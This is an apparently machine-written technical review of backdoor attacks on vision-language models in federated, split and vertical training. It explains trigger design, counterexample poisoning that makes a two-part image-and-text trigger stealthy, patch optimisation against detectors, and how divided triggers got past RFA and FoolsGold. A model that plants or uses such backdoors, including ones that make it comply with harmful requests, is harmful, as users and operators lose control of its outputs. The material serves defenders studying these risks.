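# Backdoor attacks in federated and split training of vision-language models

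## Training image-and-text models without pooling the data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the danger for anyone who outsources training or downloads a ready-made model. In one of its examples, a street-sign classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

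The risk of a backdoor attack changes when several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. Hospitals are the usual example. Each has too little data to train a good model alone, but privacy law and the limits of patient consent stop them from pooling scans and reports. Two families of methods avoid the need to pool data. In federated training, each participant (a client) trains its own copy of the model, or of a small part of it, and a server averages the results. In split training, the participants hold different pieces of a single model and pass intermediate results back and forth. In both cases, nobody can inspect all the training data, and everyone has to trust some of what the others send.

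Vision-language models take both images and text, so an attacker can put a trigger in either input or divide one trigger between them. However, Syfullah and Khalil (2026) point out in *USPLIT-VQA* that research on split training has mostly used models with only one kind of input.

### Two kinds of vision-language model

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point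 the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N pairings. Their batch size was 32,768, so each step involved about a billion comparisons.

CLIP needs no separate classifier to sort pictures into classes. The user writes out the class names, the text encoder embeds them, and the name closest to the picture wins. Write f(x) for the embedding of image x, g(c_i) for that of class name i, and τ for a "temperature" that sets how strongly the best match dominates. The probability of class i is then

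$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(c_i))/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(c_j))/\tau)}$$

The model's answer depends only on which embeddings lie close together. Moving a picture's embedding towards the wrong class name, or a class name's embedding towards the wrong pictures, can change that answer.

A visual question answering (VQA) model answers a question about a picture, such as what colour a bus is. *Bidirectional Contrastive Split Learning for Visual Question Answering* (Sun and Ochiai, 2022) describes the usual approach as classification, in which the model picks from a fixed list of answers. Current chat assistants that accept pictures instead write their answers word by word. The ten VQA models in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) have between 22.8 and 210.1 million parameters. A separate object detector,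 trained beforehand and then frozen, picks out 36 regions of the picture and passes the model a feature vector for each in place of the raw pixels. Attention layers then weight these features by their relevance to the question. The rest of the model cannot react to a pattern in the picture if the detector drops it.

CLIP processes images and text separately until it compares them at the end, whereas a visual question answering (VQA) model combines them in its middle layers. When parties split a model between them, this difference determines what each party can see.

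### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging with phones in mind. Training goes in rounds:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights of the model, $w_t$.
2. Client k trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for several passes, and arrives at weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
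3. The client sends those weights back. Its data stay where they are.
4. The server takes the weighted average, where n is the number of examples that the participating clients hold together:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

With ten clients of 1,000 examples each, every client has a weight of one tenth. If one client has 5,000 examples and the other nine still have 1,000 each, its weight rises to 5,000/14,000, or 36%. The server never sees the examples and cannot count them, so in the plain protocol it accepts whatever $n_k$ each client reports.

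McMahan and colleagues got a bad model when they averaged the weights of two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. When the two networks started from the same weights, the average beat both of them on the full training set. Each round of federated averaging therefore begins with everyone on the same global model.

In many later papers, the client sends the change in its weights instead of the weights themselves. The server averages the changes and adds the result to the global model, which is equivalent to averaging the weights if the server doesn't scale the result first. This helps defenders, who can compare the clients' changes with one another even though they can't compare them with the data. The averaging rule doesn't need the sender's identity, and McMahan and colleagues suggest that clients could send their updates anonymously. Anonymity would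 improve privacy, but the operator would lose an easy way to trace a bad contribution to its source.

### Sharing only a prompt

CLIP has hundreds of millions of parameters, and *Replication Study* (2026) calls federated training of the whole model computationally prohibitive. Federated prompt learning requires less computation because both encoders stay frozen. The clients train only a few input vectors, called prompt vectors, which replace a hand-written phrase such as "a photo of a". *An Empirical Study of Federated Prompt Learning for Vision Language Model* (2025) writes the text encoder's input as $[v_1, v_2, \dots, v_L, \text{CLASS}]$, where the L trainable vectors are followed by the class name. Training adjusts these vectors so that the embeddings of the class names better match the clients' images.

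*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) describes a round much like the one above. The server sends out the current prompt vectors, each client tunes them on its own images and labels and sends them back, and the server averages them. Only the amount of data sent is different. Sixteen vectors for CLIP's base text encoder, which is 512 numbers wide, contain 8,192 numbers. A malicious client (one that alters its data or its contribution to plant a backdoor) can affect the other clients only through these numbers, because their encoders don't change. But it has a full copy of the public model on which to practise the attack.

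The variants differ in which vectors the clients share. In *FedIA* (2026), each client uploads a global prompt for averaging and keeps a local one that suits its own data. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Federated Unsupervised Visual Recognition* (2026) uses both image and text prompts. Clients upload the image prompts but keep the text prompts, which diverged too widely between clients to average well. Clients can also share other parts of the model. *FLoRA* (2024) describes several options: a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones), an attention adapter, a linear classifier, the image encoder with a classifier, or all of CLIP. Anyone assessing a real run should find out which of these the clients send, because parts kept local can neither carry a backdoor to other clients nor protect them from one.

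### One step of split training

In split training, a client runs only part of the model. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest form for hospitals, in which the client holds the early layers and the server holds the rest. The two parts meet at the cut layer. The client runs its input x through its layers and sends the resulting activations, $z=f_c(x)$, to the server. Much of the literature calls these activations "smashed data". The server runs them through its own layers to get a prediction $\hat{y}=f_s(z)$, computes the loss L (the measure of error against the correct label), and works backwards to the cut layer. It returns the gradient $\partial L/\partial z$, which shows how each activation should change to reduce the error. The client uses that gradient to adjust its layers before the next batch.

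Split training can greatly reduce each client's computation. For an image classifier with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues report 0.15 teraflops per client, against 29.4 with federated training. But the server cannot tell whether the activations it receives come from a genuine picture, nor can the client tell whether the gradient it gets back was computed from the agreed loss. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of robust ways to verify the training process among the method's weaknesses.

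When the simple form of split learning has several clients, they take turns training. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) describes a protocol in which each client fetches the current early layers, trains them with the server, and uploads them for the next client. A client's changes are not diluted by averaging, although later clients train over them. The server holds the labels in this form. A trusted third party usually stores both halves of the model, so it is the only participant with a complete copy.

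### Other ways to cut the model

Labels can be as sensitive as the data; in medicine, the label is often the diagnosis. A U-shaped split keeps labels with the client by cutting the model in two places. The client runs the early layers and sends the activations to the server, which runs the middle layers and returns its output. The client then runs the last layers and computes the loss, and gradients follow the same path in reverse. As *LightSplit* (2026) stresses, the server sees activations and gradients but no inputs, labels or loss. This protects patients' privacy but leaves the server unable to check a client's labels.

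Syfullah and Khalil built a U-shaped split for medical VQA on BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. The client keeps the first block of each encoder and the final classifier, which total 38.8 million parameters. The server holds the other 187.9 million, including the layers that fuse image and question. They estimate that the split reduces the client's memory needs from 2,720 to 465 megabytes. The server in such a system receives separate activations for the image and the question and sends back a single fused vector.

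In vertical training, the clients hold different kinds of information about the same people. For example, one institution has the radiology images and another the pathology results, or one party has the pictures and another the text. In horizontal training, each client has complete records of different people. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, distinguish an active party, which knows the task and the labels, from passive parties, which supply features. The active party sends out an ID for each record. Every passive party runs its own data for that ID through its own network and returns an embedding. The active party joins the embeddings end to end, makes the prediction, and sends each passive party only the gradient for its own embedding, without having to reveal the prediction.

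Vertical training differs in that the finished model still needs an embedding from every passive party to answer a query. A malicious passive party can therefore put a trigger directly into its embedding when the system is in use, without altering an image. Removing that party is also hard because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it typically means rebuilding the whole system.

*SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) combines splitting with averaging, mainly so that clients can train in parallel instead of waiting their turn. It uses two servers. The main server holds the later layers, receives activations and labels from every client, and returns gradients. The "fed server" collects the clients' versions of the early layers and averages them. In the basic version, the main server also averages its own updates across clients. A variant skips this second averaging and processes the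 clients' activations one after another in random order. Neither server has access to the layers the other handles, but this separation lasts only as long as different operators run them. Sun and Ochiai describe a version for visual question answering (VQA) in which each client holds both ends of the model and all three parts are averaged. They then present their own contrastive method, BiCSL.

Pipeline training also splits a model's layers across machines, usually because the model is too big or too expensive for one participant rather than to protect privacy. Each machine runs one block of layers, called a stage, and passes activations to the next. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) uses a text-only language model split into four stages of four layers each. The holder of a middle stage sees neither the input text nor the output text,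 but it fully controls the weights in its stage and knows the public model from which training began. Larger set-ups run several copies of each stage. In *SENTINEL* (2026), a group of workers runs each stage at once and traffic between stages passes through verifier nodes, which makes it possible to check a worker's output by comparison. A pipeline with one machine per stage has nothing to compare that output with.

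### Measuring a backdoor

Gu and colleagues require a backdoored model to be accurate enough on the user's validation data for the user to accept it, and to give a different output from an honestly trained model on inputs with the trigger. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses that output. For predictive models, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) at the US standards institute NIST, classifies backdoor poisoning as a violation of integrity, not availability, because the system keeps running and gives wrong answers only to certain inputs. "Poisoning" on its own often means an attack that lowers the model's performance in general, which is much easier to notice.

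In a hypothetical example, ten hospitals with 1,000 labelled scans each train a classifier for ten conditions, including "normal". A malicious hospital adds a small white square to 200 of its scans and relabels them "normal". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 20% of that hospital's data but 2% of the data across all ten hospitals, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the total is stated. If the attacker instead leaves the data unchanged and alters the weights or activations it sends, the poisoning rate does not describe the attack.

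The tester has 1,000 fresh scans, 100 for each condition. Without the square, the model classifies 890 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 89%. A model trained without the attack might reach 90%, so the difference would probably not raise suspicion. The tester then adds the square to all 1,000 scans, and the model labels 815 of them "normal". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output, which by the simplest count is 81.5% here. Khan and colleagues calculate it this way and call it backdoor accuracy.

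But 100 of the scans were normal to begin with, and the model correctly called 95 of those "normal". Leaving out all 100 gives 720 out of 900, or 80%. Walmer and colleagues use this stricter count, skipping any question for which one of the ten human annotators had already given the attacker's target answer. The choice hardly matters when an attack works well, but it matters a good deal when an attack fails, because a model with no backdoor that recognised those 95 normal scans would still score 9.5% on the looser count, which includes all 1,000 scans.

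Testers also need to compare a high attack success rate (ASR) with the rate on an honestly trained model. Some patterns, called adversarial examples, fool models that nobody has tampered with, so only the excess over the honest model's rate is evidence of a backdoor. For a trigger with one part in the image and one in the text, testers also measure the image-only and text-only rates by using each part alone.

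### Who sees what, and who can change it

Readers assessing a planned or existing training run can start by finding its form in the table below. "Sees" covers what the protocol gives a party during normal training. It excludes anything the party might reconstruct, such as the private inputs recovered from activations in the attacks that Shabbir and colleagues review. The last column matters for testing, because examining the whole model requires either a party that has all of it or the cooperation of every party that has a piece. Real systems mix the forms, and a mixed system needs a row for each role that a party plays.

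| Form of training | Party | Sees | Can alter | Who holds the complete model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Client | Its own data; the global model in each round it joins | Its data and labels; the weights it sends; the number of examples it reports | Server and every client |
| | Server | Each client's weights, but no data | The average; the model it sends out | |
| Federated prompt learning | Client | Its own data; the frozen model; the shared prompt | Its data and labels; the prompt vectors it sends | Every client, and the server if it loads the public encoders; where clients keep a private prompt, only the client has its own version |
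| | Server | The shared prompt vectors | The averaged prompt | |
| Split, labels at the server | Client | Its own data; the early layers; gradients at the cut layer | Its inputs; the labels it supplies; its activations; the early layers it hands on | Neither; usually a trusted third party that stores both halves |
| | Server | Activations and labels | The later layers; the gradients it returns | |
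| Split, U-shaped | Client | Its own data, labels and loss; both ends of the model | All of these, and the activations and gradients it sends | Nobody during training |
| | Server | Activations and gradients | The middle layers; the activations and gradients it returns | |
| Vertical | Passive party | Its own features; gradients for its own embedding | Its own network; its embeddings, in training and in use | Nobody, even after training |
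| | Active party | The task, the labels and all embeddings | The labels; the top layers; the gradients it returns | |
| Split and federated combined (SplitFed) | Client | Its own data; the early layers; gradients at the cut layer | Its data and labels; its activations; the early layers it sends | Nobody, unless one operator runs both servers |
| | Main server | Activations and, in the basic version, labels | The later layers; the gradients it returns | |
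| | Fed server | Each client's early layers | The average of the early layers | |
| Pipeline | Holder of a middle stage | Activations and gradients from its neighbours; its own weights | Its own weights; the activations and gradients it passes on | Nobody during training, though all may have the public starting model |
| | Holder of the first or last stage | The same, plus the input (first) or the output (last) | The same, plus the input or the output | |

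## Triggers divided between the image and the text

Walmer and colleagues introduced the "dual-key" trigger, which has one part in the image and one in the text, for visual question answering (VQA). In their main example, the model answers "wallet" to any question about any picture if the question begins with the word "consider" and the picture has a small patch in the middle. If only one of these is present, the model should answer normally.

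Attackers would split a trigger between the image and the text to make the backdoor harder to notice. Users sometimes type an unusual word or photograph something that resembles a patch, and one such accident could activate a one-part trigger, producing an answer odd enough to make somebody investigate the model. A two-part trigger is activated by accident only if both happen in the same query. But this holds only if the model has learned to respond to the two parts together, and the simplest way of training it produces a model that responds to the word alone.

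Walmer and colleagues trained their models centrally. Their attacker controls everything except the object detector, which comes from a trusted source and stays frozen. A malicious client in a federated run has much less control, because honest clients' contributions dilute its own. Their figures are therefore closer to a best case for the attacker than to what one should expect in shared training.

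### Teaching the model to need both parts

Walmer and colleagues first took the obvious approach of adding both the word and the patch to 1% of the training examples and changing the answers to "wallet". The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% with both parts, but it was also 100% with the word alone, so the backdoor did not require the patch. Even with the best patch they found, the word alone worked on 98.2% of questions.

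The model had learned to predict the answer from the word "consider" alone. Every training example that began with that word had the answer "wallet", so the patch added no information. The word is also much easier to learn than the patch, because it is the same token every time, while the features the model receives from the patch vary from picture to picture.

The remedy is to include counterexamples. Walmer and colleagues divide the poisoned data into three equal groups:

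- examples with both the word and the patch, whose answer the attacker changes to "wallet"
- examples with only the word, which keep their correct answer
- examples with only the patch, which also keep their correct answer

In a training set of 30,000 questions with a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker alters 300 examples, 100 in each group. A model that answered "wallet" whenever the trigger word appeared would be wrong on half of the 200 altered examples that contain it, so training pushes the model to use the patch as well. Only 100 of the 300 altered examples have a wrong answer, so there are also fewer errors for someone inspecting the labels to find.

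The text-only and image-only rates show whether the model has learned to require both parts of the trigger. If it has, each rate should be close to the rate at which a model without the backdoor gives the target answer. Walmer and colleagues kept that baseline near zero by choosing a target outside the 1,000 most common answers in the training data. Always answering "wallet" would score about 0.002% on their validation questions, compared with 24% for always answering "yes".

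### Getting a patch past the object detector

Counterexamples help only if the model can detect whether the patch is present. The VQA models in these experiments get all their visual information from a frozen detector that was not trained to detect coloured squares. Walmer and colleagues show cases in which a plain square produces no new detection, and others in which the detector labels a blue square as a blue sign or a magenta one as a lit screen.

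They compared five single-colour patches, five crops of real objects, and five patches optimised for the detector. To optimise a patch, they picked an object and an attribute, such as "flowers" and "purple", and adjusted the patch's pixels until the detector reported that combination. With p for the patch and x for a training picture, the objective is

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{i}\mathrm{CE}\big(y^{i}_{\text{obj}},t_{\text{obj}}\big)+\lambda\sum_{i}\mathrm{CE}\big(y^{i}_{\text{attr}},t_{\text{attr}}\big)$$

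Here $y^{i}_{\text{obj}}$ and $y^{i}_{\text{attr}}$ are the detector's predictions for region i of picture x with the patch on it, and $t_{\text{obj}}$ and $t_{\text{attr}}$ are the chosen object and attribute. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the detector gives more probability to the chosen label, and λ sets the weight of the attribute term. Optimization changes the patch but not the detector's weights. The detector then reports purple flowers in the patched picture, often in several overlapping regions, and the VQA model can learn from that output.

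Walmer and colleagues trained eight models for each design, each from a different random starting point. The patch was a tenth as wide as the picture's shorter side, and the poisoning rate was 1%. The most effective single-colour patch had an average ASR of 80.1%, and across the five colours the word alone set off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions. The optimised purple-flowers patch had an ASR of 98.3% with both parts of the trigger present and a text-only rate of 1.1%. The other four optimised patches had an ASR of at least 89% and a text-only rate of at most 11%. Crops of real objects often did worse than plain colours, so showing the detector a picture of the chosen object is not enough. The image-only rate stayed below 0.3% for every design.

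None of this affected ordinary performance. Clean accuracy was 60.70% with the purple-flowers backdoor, compared with 60.75% for honest models.

The next experiments varied the poisoning rate and the position of the patch, using the purple-flowers patch and a magenta square, which they treated as the best of the plain ones:

| Patch | Training | ASR with both parts | Text-only rate |
|---|---|---|---|
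| Magenta | 1% poisoned | 78.5% | 22.7% |
| Magenta | 1% poisoned, patch in random positions | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| Magenta | 0.1% poisoned | 66.7% | 45.1% |
| Magenta | 1% poisoned, no counterexamples | 100% | 100% |
| Purple flowers | 1% poisoned | 98.3% | 1.1% |
| Purple flowers | 1% poisoned, patch in random positions | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Purple flowers | 0.1% poisoned | 91.1% | 1.3% |
| Purple flowers | 1% poisoned, no counterexamples | 100% | 98.2% |

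With less poisoned data, the magenta backdoor became weaker and leaked more through the word, while the purple-flowers backdoor lost some strength but hardly leaked more. Raising the poisoning rate above 1% helped the attacker little. At a 10% rate, clean accuracy fell by 0.21 points with the magenta square and 0.12 with the optimised patch, too little for a user to notice. Larger patches worked better, but the optimised patch was close to its best at a tenth of the picture's shorter side.

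Optimisation doesn't guarantee a good patch. For the largest of the four detectors, a blue-flowers patch had an ASR of 93.4% and a text-only rate of 6.2%, while a blue-pen patch had an ASR of only 70.5% and a text-only rate of 37.7%. The choice of VQA model matters too. An attacker would have to make several patches and keep the best, which is practical because each took between less than an hour and about six hours on one graphics processor. The attacker also needs a copy of the detector, and every client has the equivalent in a run built on a public, frozen image encoder.

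### The odds of an accidental activation

Walmer and colleagues write that the likelihood of accidental discovery becomes "exponentially smaller" when a backdoor has triggers in more than one input. In an invented example, the trigger word begins 1 question in 1,000 by chance, and something close enough to the trigger patch appears in 1 picture in 10,000. If the two events are independent and the backdoor needs both, it would activate by accident about once in 10 million queries.

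But a real backdoor sometimes goes off with one part. Write $p_t$ and $p_v$ for the chances of meeting the text part and the visual part, a for the ASR with both, and $r_t$ and $r_v$ for the text-only and image-only rates. The chance of an accidental activation is

$$P = p_t\,p_v\,a \;+\; p_t(1-p_v)\,r_t \;+\; (1-p_t)\,p_v\,r_v$$

With the purple-flowers patch, $r_t$ is 1.1%, so the middle term alone is 0.001 × 0.011, or about 1 in 91,000. That is 110 times as likely as the 1-in-10-million coincidence. About 97% of accidental activations would come from the word alone. The patch alone would add few because it is rare and its image-only rate is about 0.2%.

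| Backdoor | Rate that decides the odds | Accidental activations |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, no leakage | none | 1 in 10 million |
| Two parts, purple-flowers patch | 1.1% text-only | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two parts, plain patch | 30% text-only | 1 in 3,300 |
| Purple-flowers patch as the whole trigger | 97.3% ASR | 1 in 10,300 |
| Word as the whole trigger | 100% ASR | 1 in 1,000 |

The last two rows use the success rates that Walmer and colleagues measured for one-part triggers. On these assumptions, the two-part backdoor with a good patch is about nine times less likely to go off by accident than one that uses the patch alone, which is a real advantage but not an exponential one. With a plain patch, the two-part backdoor is about three times more likely to go off by accident than the patch alone. An attacker who can't lower the text-only rate would therefore be better off using the patch alone.

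Coincidence becomes the main risk only when the text-only rate falls below the chance of encountering the patch, which is 0.01% in this example. Showing that the rate is that low would require no activations in about 30,000 questions containing the word, because if no activation occurs in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence).

Users also reuse the same wording, so someone who begins half of their questions with "consider" would get an unexplained "wallet" about once in 180 questions, even with the purple-flowers patch.

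### Counterexamples in newer models

Walmer and colleagues worked with models of at most 210 million parameters that choose from a list of answers. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) repeats the test on two models of about seven billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which write their answers word by word. The training set has 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones. Fine-tuning changes the language model and the layer that feeds image features into it, but not the image encoder.

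The benchmark covers five attack goals: making the model refuse every request, add a fixed sentence to its answers, comply with harmful requests, call a car a banana, or answer as if every picture were the Mona Lisa. It also compares several kinds of two-part trigger. Without counterexamples in the training data, the text part alone works almost as often as both parts together for most goals, which matches Walmer's result. The text alone worked less often for the car-and-banana goal, but that attack was also much weaker.

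The benchmark then adds two counterexamples for each poisoned example, one with only the text part and one with only the image part. These come on top of its 1% poisoning rate, which counts only examples with a changed output, whereas Walmer's 1% includes all three groups. A selection of the results:

| Model and goal | Trigger | Without counterexamples: text only / both | With counterexamples: text only / both |
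|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, refusal | Word and noise patch | 100% / 100% | 79.1% / 81.7% |
| LLaVA, refusal | VL-Trojan | 100% / 100% | 9.3% / 98.8% |
| LLaVA, Mona Lisa | Walmer's design, adapted | 97.0% / 98.4% | 43.4% / 55.5% |
| Qwen, refusal | Word and noise patch | 99.8% / 100% | 9.8% / 93.6% |
| Qwen, added sentence | VL-Trojan | 100% / 100% | 22.1% / 66.8% |
| Qwen, Mona Lisa | Walmer's design, adapted | 94.9% / 98.3% | 3.1% / 95.7% |

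*BackdoorVLM* concludes that text still overwhelms the image after this training. This is true in the sense that the text-only rate is higher than the image-only rate in 32 of the 34 combinations of model, trigger and goal. But the counterexamples brought the text-only rate below 10% in 22 of those combinations, whereas without them it was never below 14%. The conclusion fits the LLaVA results with a noise patch far better than most of the Qwen results.

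Visibility probably explains part of the difference, as it did with the object detector. The noise patch is a small square that the benchmark puts in random places. Used alone as a trigger, at the same poisoning rate, it never made LLaVA refuse. If LLaVA cannot detect the patch, it cannot distinguish the half of the training examples with the trigger word that call for a refusal from the half that call for a normal answer. The near-identical rates of 79.1% and 81.7% are consistent with this. VL-Trojan, an attack with an optimised patch and its own text trigger, separated the two conditions much better on LLaVA. But optimisation was not always enough, as the adapted version of Walmer's design still had a text-only rate of 43.4% with a patch optimised against CLIP.

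Along with the lower leakage, success with both parts of the trigger fell in 32 of the 34 combinations, sometimes by half or more. An attacker who mainly wants a dependable backdoor may therefore prefer to skip the counterexamples, in which case the text alone triggers the backdoor and the image patch is unnecessary. A defender shouldn't assume that an attack described as multimodal needs both inputs.

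### Collapse onto the text in image-editing models

*When One Modality Rules Them All* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same preference for text in InstructPix2Pix, which edits a picture to follow a written instruction. InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model, meaning that it generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The backdoor makes it produce a fixed picture, such as a cat, whatever the instruction. One trigger pairs a white box in the picture with the made-up word "mignneko" in the text.

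Their measure gives each part a share of the credit. Let v(S) be the score when the set S of trigger parts is present: the similarity of the output to the attacker's picture, minus its similarity to the correct output. With I for the image part and T for the text part, the image part's share and the interaction between the parts are

$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\big[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(I,T)-v(T)\big]$$

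$$\mathcal{I}=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

Swapping I and T in the formula gives the text part's share. If the score rises from 0 to 1 only when both parts are present, each part's share is 0.5 and the interaction is 1. If the text part alone raises the score to 1 and the image part has no effect, the shares are 1 for text and 0 for the image, and the interaction is 0.

When 5% of the training examples contained both the white box and "mignneko", the text's share was 0.953, the image's was 0.0045, and the interaction was −0.009. Across three trigger pairs, three poisoning rates and two poisoning methods, the text's share ranged from 0.74 to 1.00, the image's never exceeded 0.14, and the interaction was always negative. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "backdoor modality collapse".

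When Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data with an image trigger alone, it succeeded on 61% to 78% of triggered inputs, while a text trigger alone succeeded on 99.6%. The image part lost its influence when the text part was available during the same training. They suggest that the text gives stronger and more consistent gradients, and that the model discards fine image details that are hard to line up with the text. Their experiments don't separate these two hypotheses.

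The trigger with the largest image share, which combines glasses with the word "anonymous", shows the redundancy. At a 5% poisoning rate with single-part examples included, the reported averages imply that the glasses raised the score by about 0.23 on their own, but by only about 0.01 when the input already had the word.

However, neither way of poisoning the data trained the model to require both parts of the trigger. One used only examples with both parts. The other used three equal groups, as Walmer did (both parts, image only and text only), but paired all three with the attacker's picture, which trained the model to respond to either part alone. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about what a diffusion model would learn if examples with only one part were paired with normal outputs. It is better evidence that the image part of a trigger is fragile, since its effect nearly vanished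 even when a third of the poisoned examples trained the model to respond to it alone.

### Dividing a trigger among clients

In federated training, an attacker can also divide a trigger among malicious clients, so that each trains with a different piece. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, short for "distributed backdoor attack", cut a small pattern of bars into four and gave one piece to each of four clients. No client trained on the complete pattern, but the attacker used it on the finished model. The experiments covered three image classification datasets and one dataset of loan records, so the trigger was divided within a single image or loan record, not between image and text.

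Xie and colleagues compared the four clients with a single attacker who used the complete pattern, keeping the total number of altered pixels about equal. When the attackers took part in every round, the divided trigger had the higher ASR on all four datasets. In other attacks, each malicious client contributed only once and scaled up its update to outweigh the honest ones. On handwritten digits, the divided trigger still worked 89% of the time 50 rounds later, compared with 21% for the single attacker's trigger.

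The divided attack also got past two defensive aggregation rules, RFA and FoolsGold, more easily. RFA replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, which reduces the pull of outlying updates. On a dataset of 200 image classes, it held off the single attacker for at least 80 rounds but failed against the four clients, whose updates were closer to the median. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that keep sending similar updates. On the digits, the single attacker's success rate was only 2.9% by round 30, while the divided attack's reached 91.6%. Xie and colleagues report that FoolsGold gave each of the four clients a lower weight than the single attacker, but their combined weight can still be greater.

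The experiment compared four attackers with one, so it changed the number of attackers and the division of the trigger at the same time. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated the two by adding a case in which four attackers all use the complete trigger. Their 875 training runs used image classifiers and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round.

Going from one attacker to four or more raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every setting measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. With equal tuning, dividing the trigger among the same attackers instead of giving each the complete trigger changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a reproduction of the single-contribution attack on small photographs, the divided trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker after 100 honest rounds, which agrees with the original result. But four attackers with the complete trigger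 kept 22.8 points more, and one attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the original advantage therefore came from making four contributions instead of one.

The aggregation defences that Lian and colleagues tried also detected and filtered updates with divided and complete triggers alike. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) describes division as a handicap for the attacker because a diluted attack needs more poisoned examples, which can show up as an anomaly when the server combines the updates. The idea has nevertheless spread, and *DBA-DFL* (2025) adapts it to federated training without a central server by dividing the trigger within each cluster of participants.

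Lian and colleagues found that the divided trigger did beat the complete one on three datasets when the pieces sat in the four corners of the image instead of close together. Xie and colleagues had found a low ASR with the pieces in the corners. Both findings can be right, because Xie and colleagues compared different layouts of a divided trigger, while Lian and colleagues compared a divided trigger with a complete one in the same layout.

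Training on separate pieces also does not make the backdoor depend on all of them. In models that Lian and colleagues trained this way, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the complete trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. No model required every piece. This is expected because each malicious client trains the model to respond to its own piece alone. The model learns several overlapping backdoors, so a defence that removes the response to the complete trigger may leave some of the pieces able to activate a backdoor.

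### Single-part rates in federated and split training

For image-and-text triggers, success rates for both the image part alone and the text part alone seem to have been measured only in centralised training so far. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of coordinated backdoor attacks in federated training. Only Xie's study and one on graph data report how well single pieces of a trigger work, and none of the attacks listed pairs an image part with a text part. Lian and colleagues also looked at fifteen papers, mostly proposing defences, that use Xie's attack as a test case, and none tests whether single pieces still work. In split training, Sun and Ochiai attacked their own VQA method, BiCSL, with a two-part trigger.

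The figures from centralised training may not hold in federated or split training. If one malicious client alters only pictures, another alters only questions, and both change the answers to the same target, the model would learn to respond to either part alone, judging by the results with divided image triggers. A stealthy attacker wants the model to respond only when both parts are present. To train it to do that, the attacker must be able to alter the picture, question and answer of the same example, and to add counterexamples. A client in ordinary federated training can do this with its own data, but in vertical training, where one institution has the pictures and another the text, neither can do it alone.

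Averaging with honest clients could also change how often half of a two-part trigger activates the backdoor by itself. When Walmer and colleagues cut the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1%, the success rate of the text half alone rose from 22.7% to 45.1% for triggers with a plain patch. If dilution by honest clients acts like a lower poisoning rate, the text half of a trigger with a weak patch would work alone more often in a federated run, and more users would activate the backdoor by accident. With an optimised patch, the text-only rate barely rose, so a careful attacker might avoid the problem. Both predictions are guesses until somebody measures these rates in a federated run.

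## Judging the exposure of federated training

Averaging with honest clients' updates weakens a malicious client's update in a single round, but it gives much less protection over a whole training run because the malicious client can send the same update again in the next round.

### How far averaging dilutes an attack

Suppose five of 20 equally weighted clients are malicious. In one round, each of the five raises the same parameter by 0.8, and the other 15 leave it unchanged. The average rises by 5 × 0.8 / 20, or 0.2. The next round starts from the new value, and the five raise it again.

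To see where this leads, suppose the malicious clients want the parameter at a particular value and send back that value every time, while the honest clients return whatever they received. If a share ρ of the clients is malicious, the fraction of the original distance that remains after t rounds is

$$(1-\rho)^t$$

Five clients in 20 cover 90% of the distance in about eight rounds. A single client in 20 needs 45 rounds, still well within a 100-round run.

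Honest clients may also push back. If each of them moves the parameter a fraction b of the way to its original value in every round, the parameter settles at

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)\,b}$$

of the distance the attackers want. For five malicious clients in 20, that is 77% when b is 0.1 and only 25% when b is 1. So the strength of the honest clients' resistance matters as well as their number. Their data don't contain the trigger, so they resist only where the backdoor and the ordinary task compete for the same parameters. Real models are far more complicated than one number, but competition of this kind seems likelier in a prompt of a few thousand numbers than in a full model with hundreds of millions.

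### Replacing the model in one round

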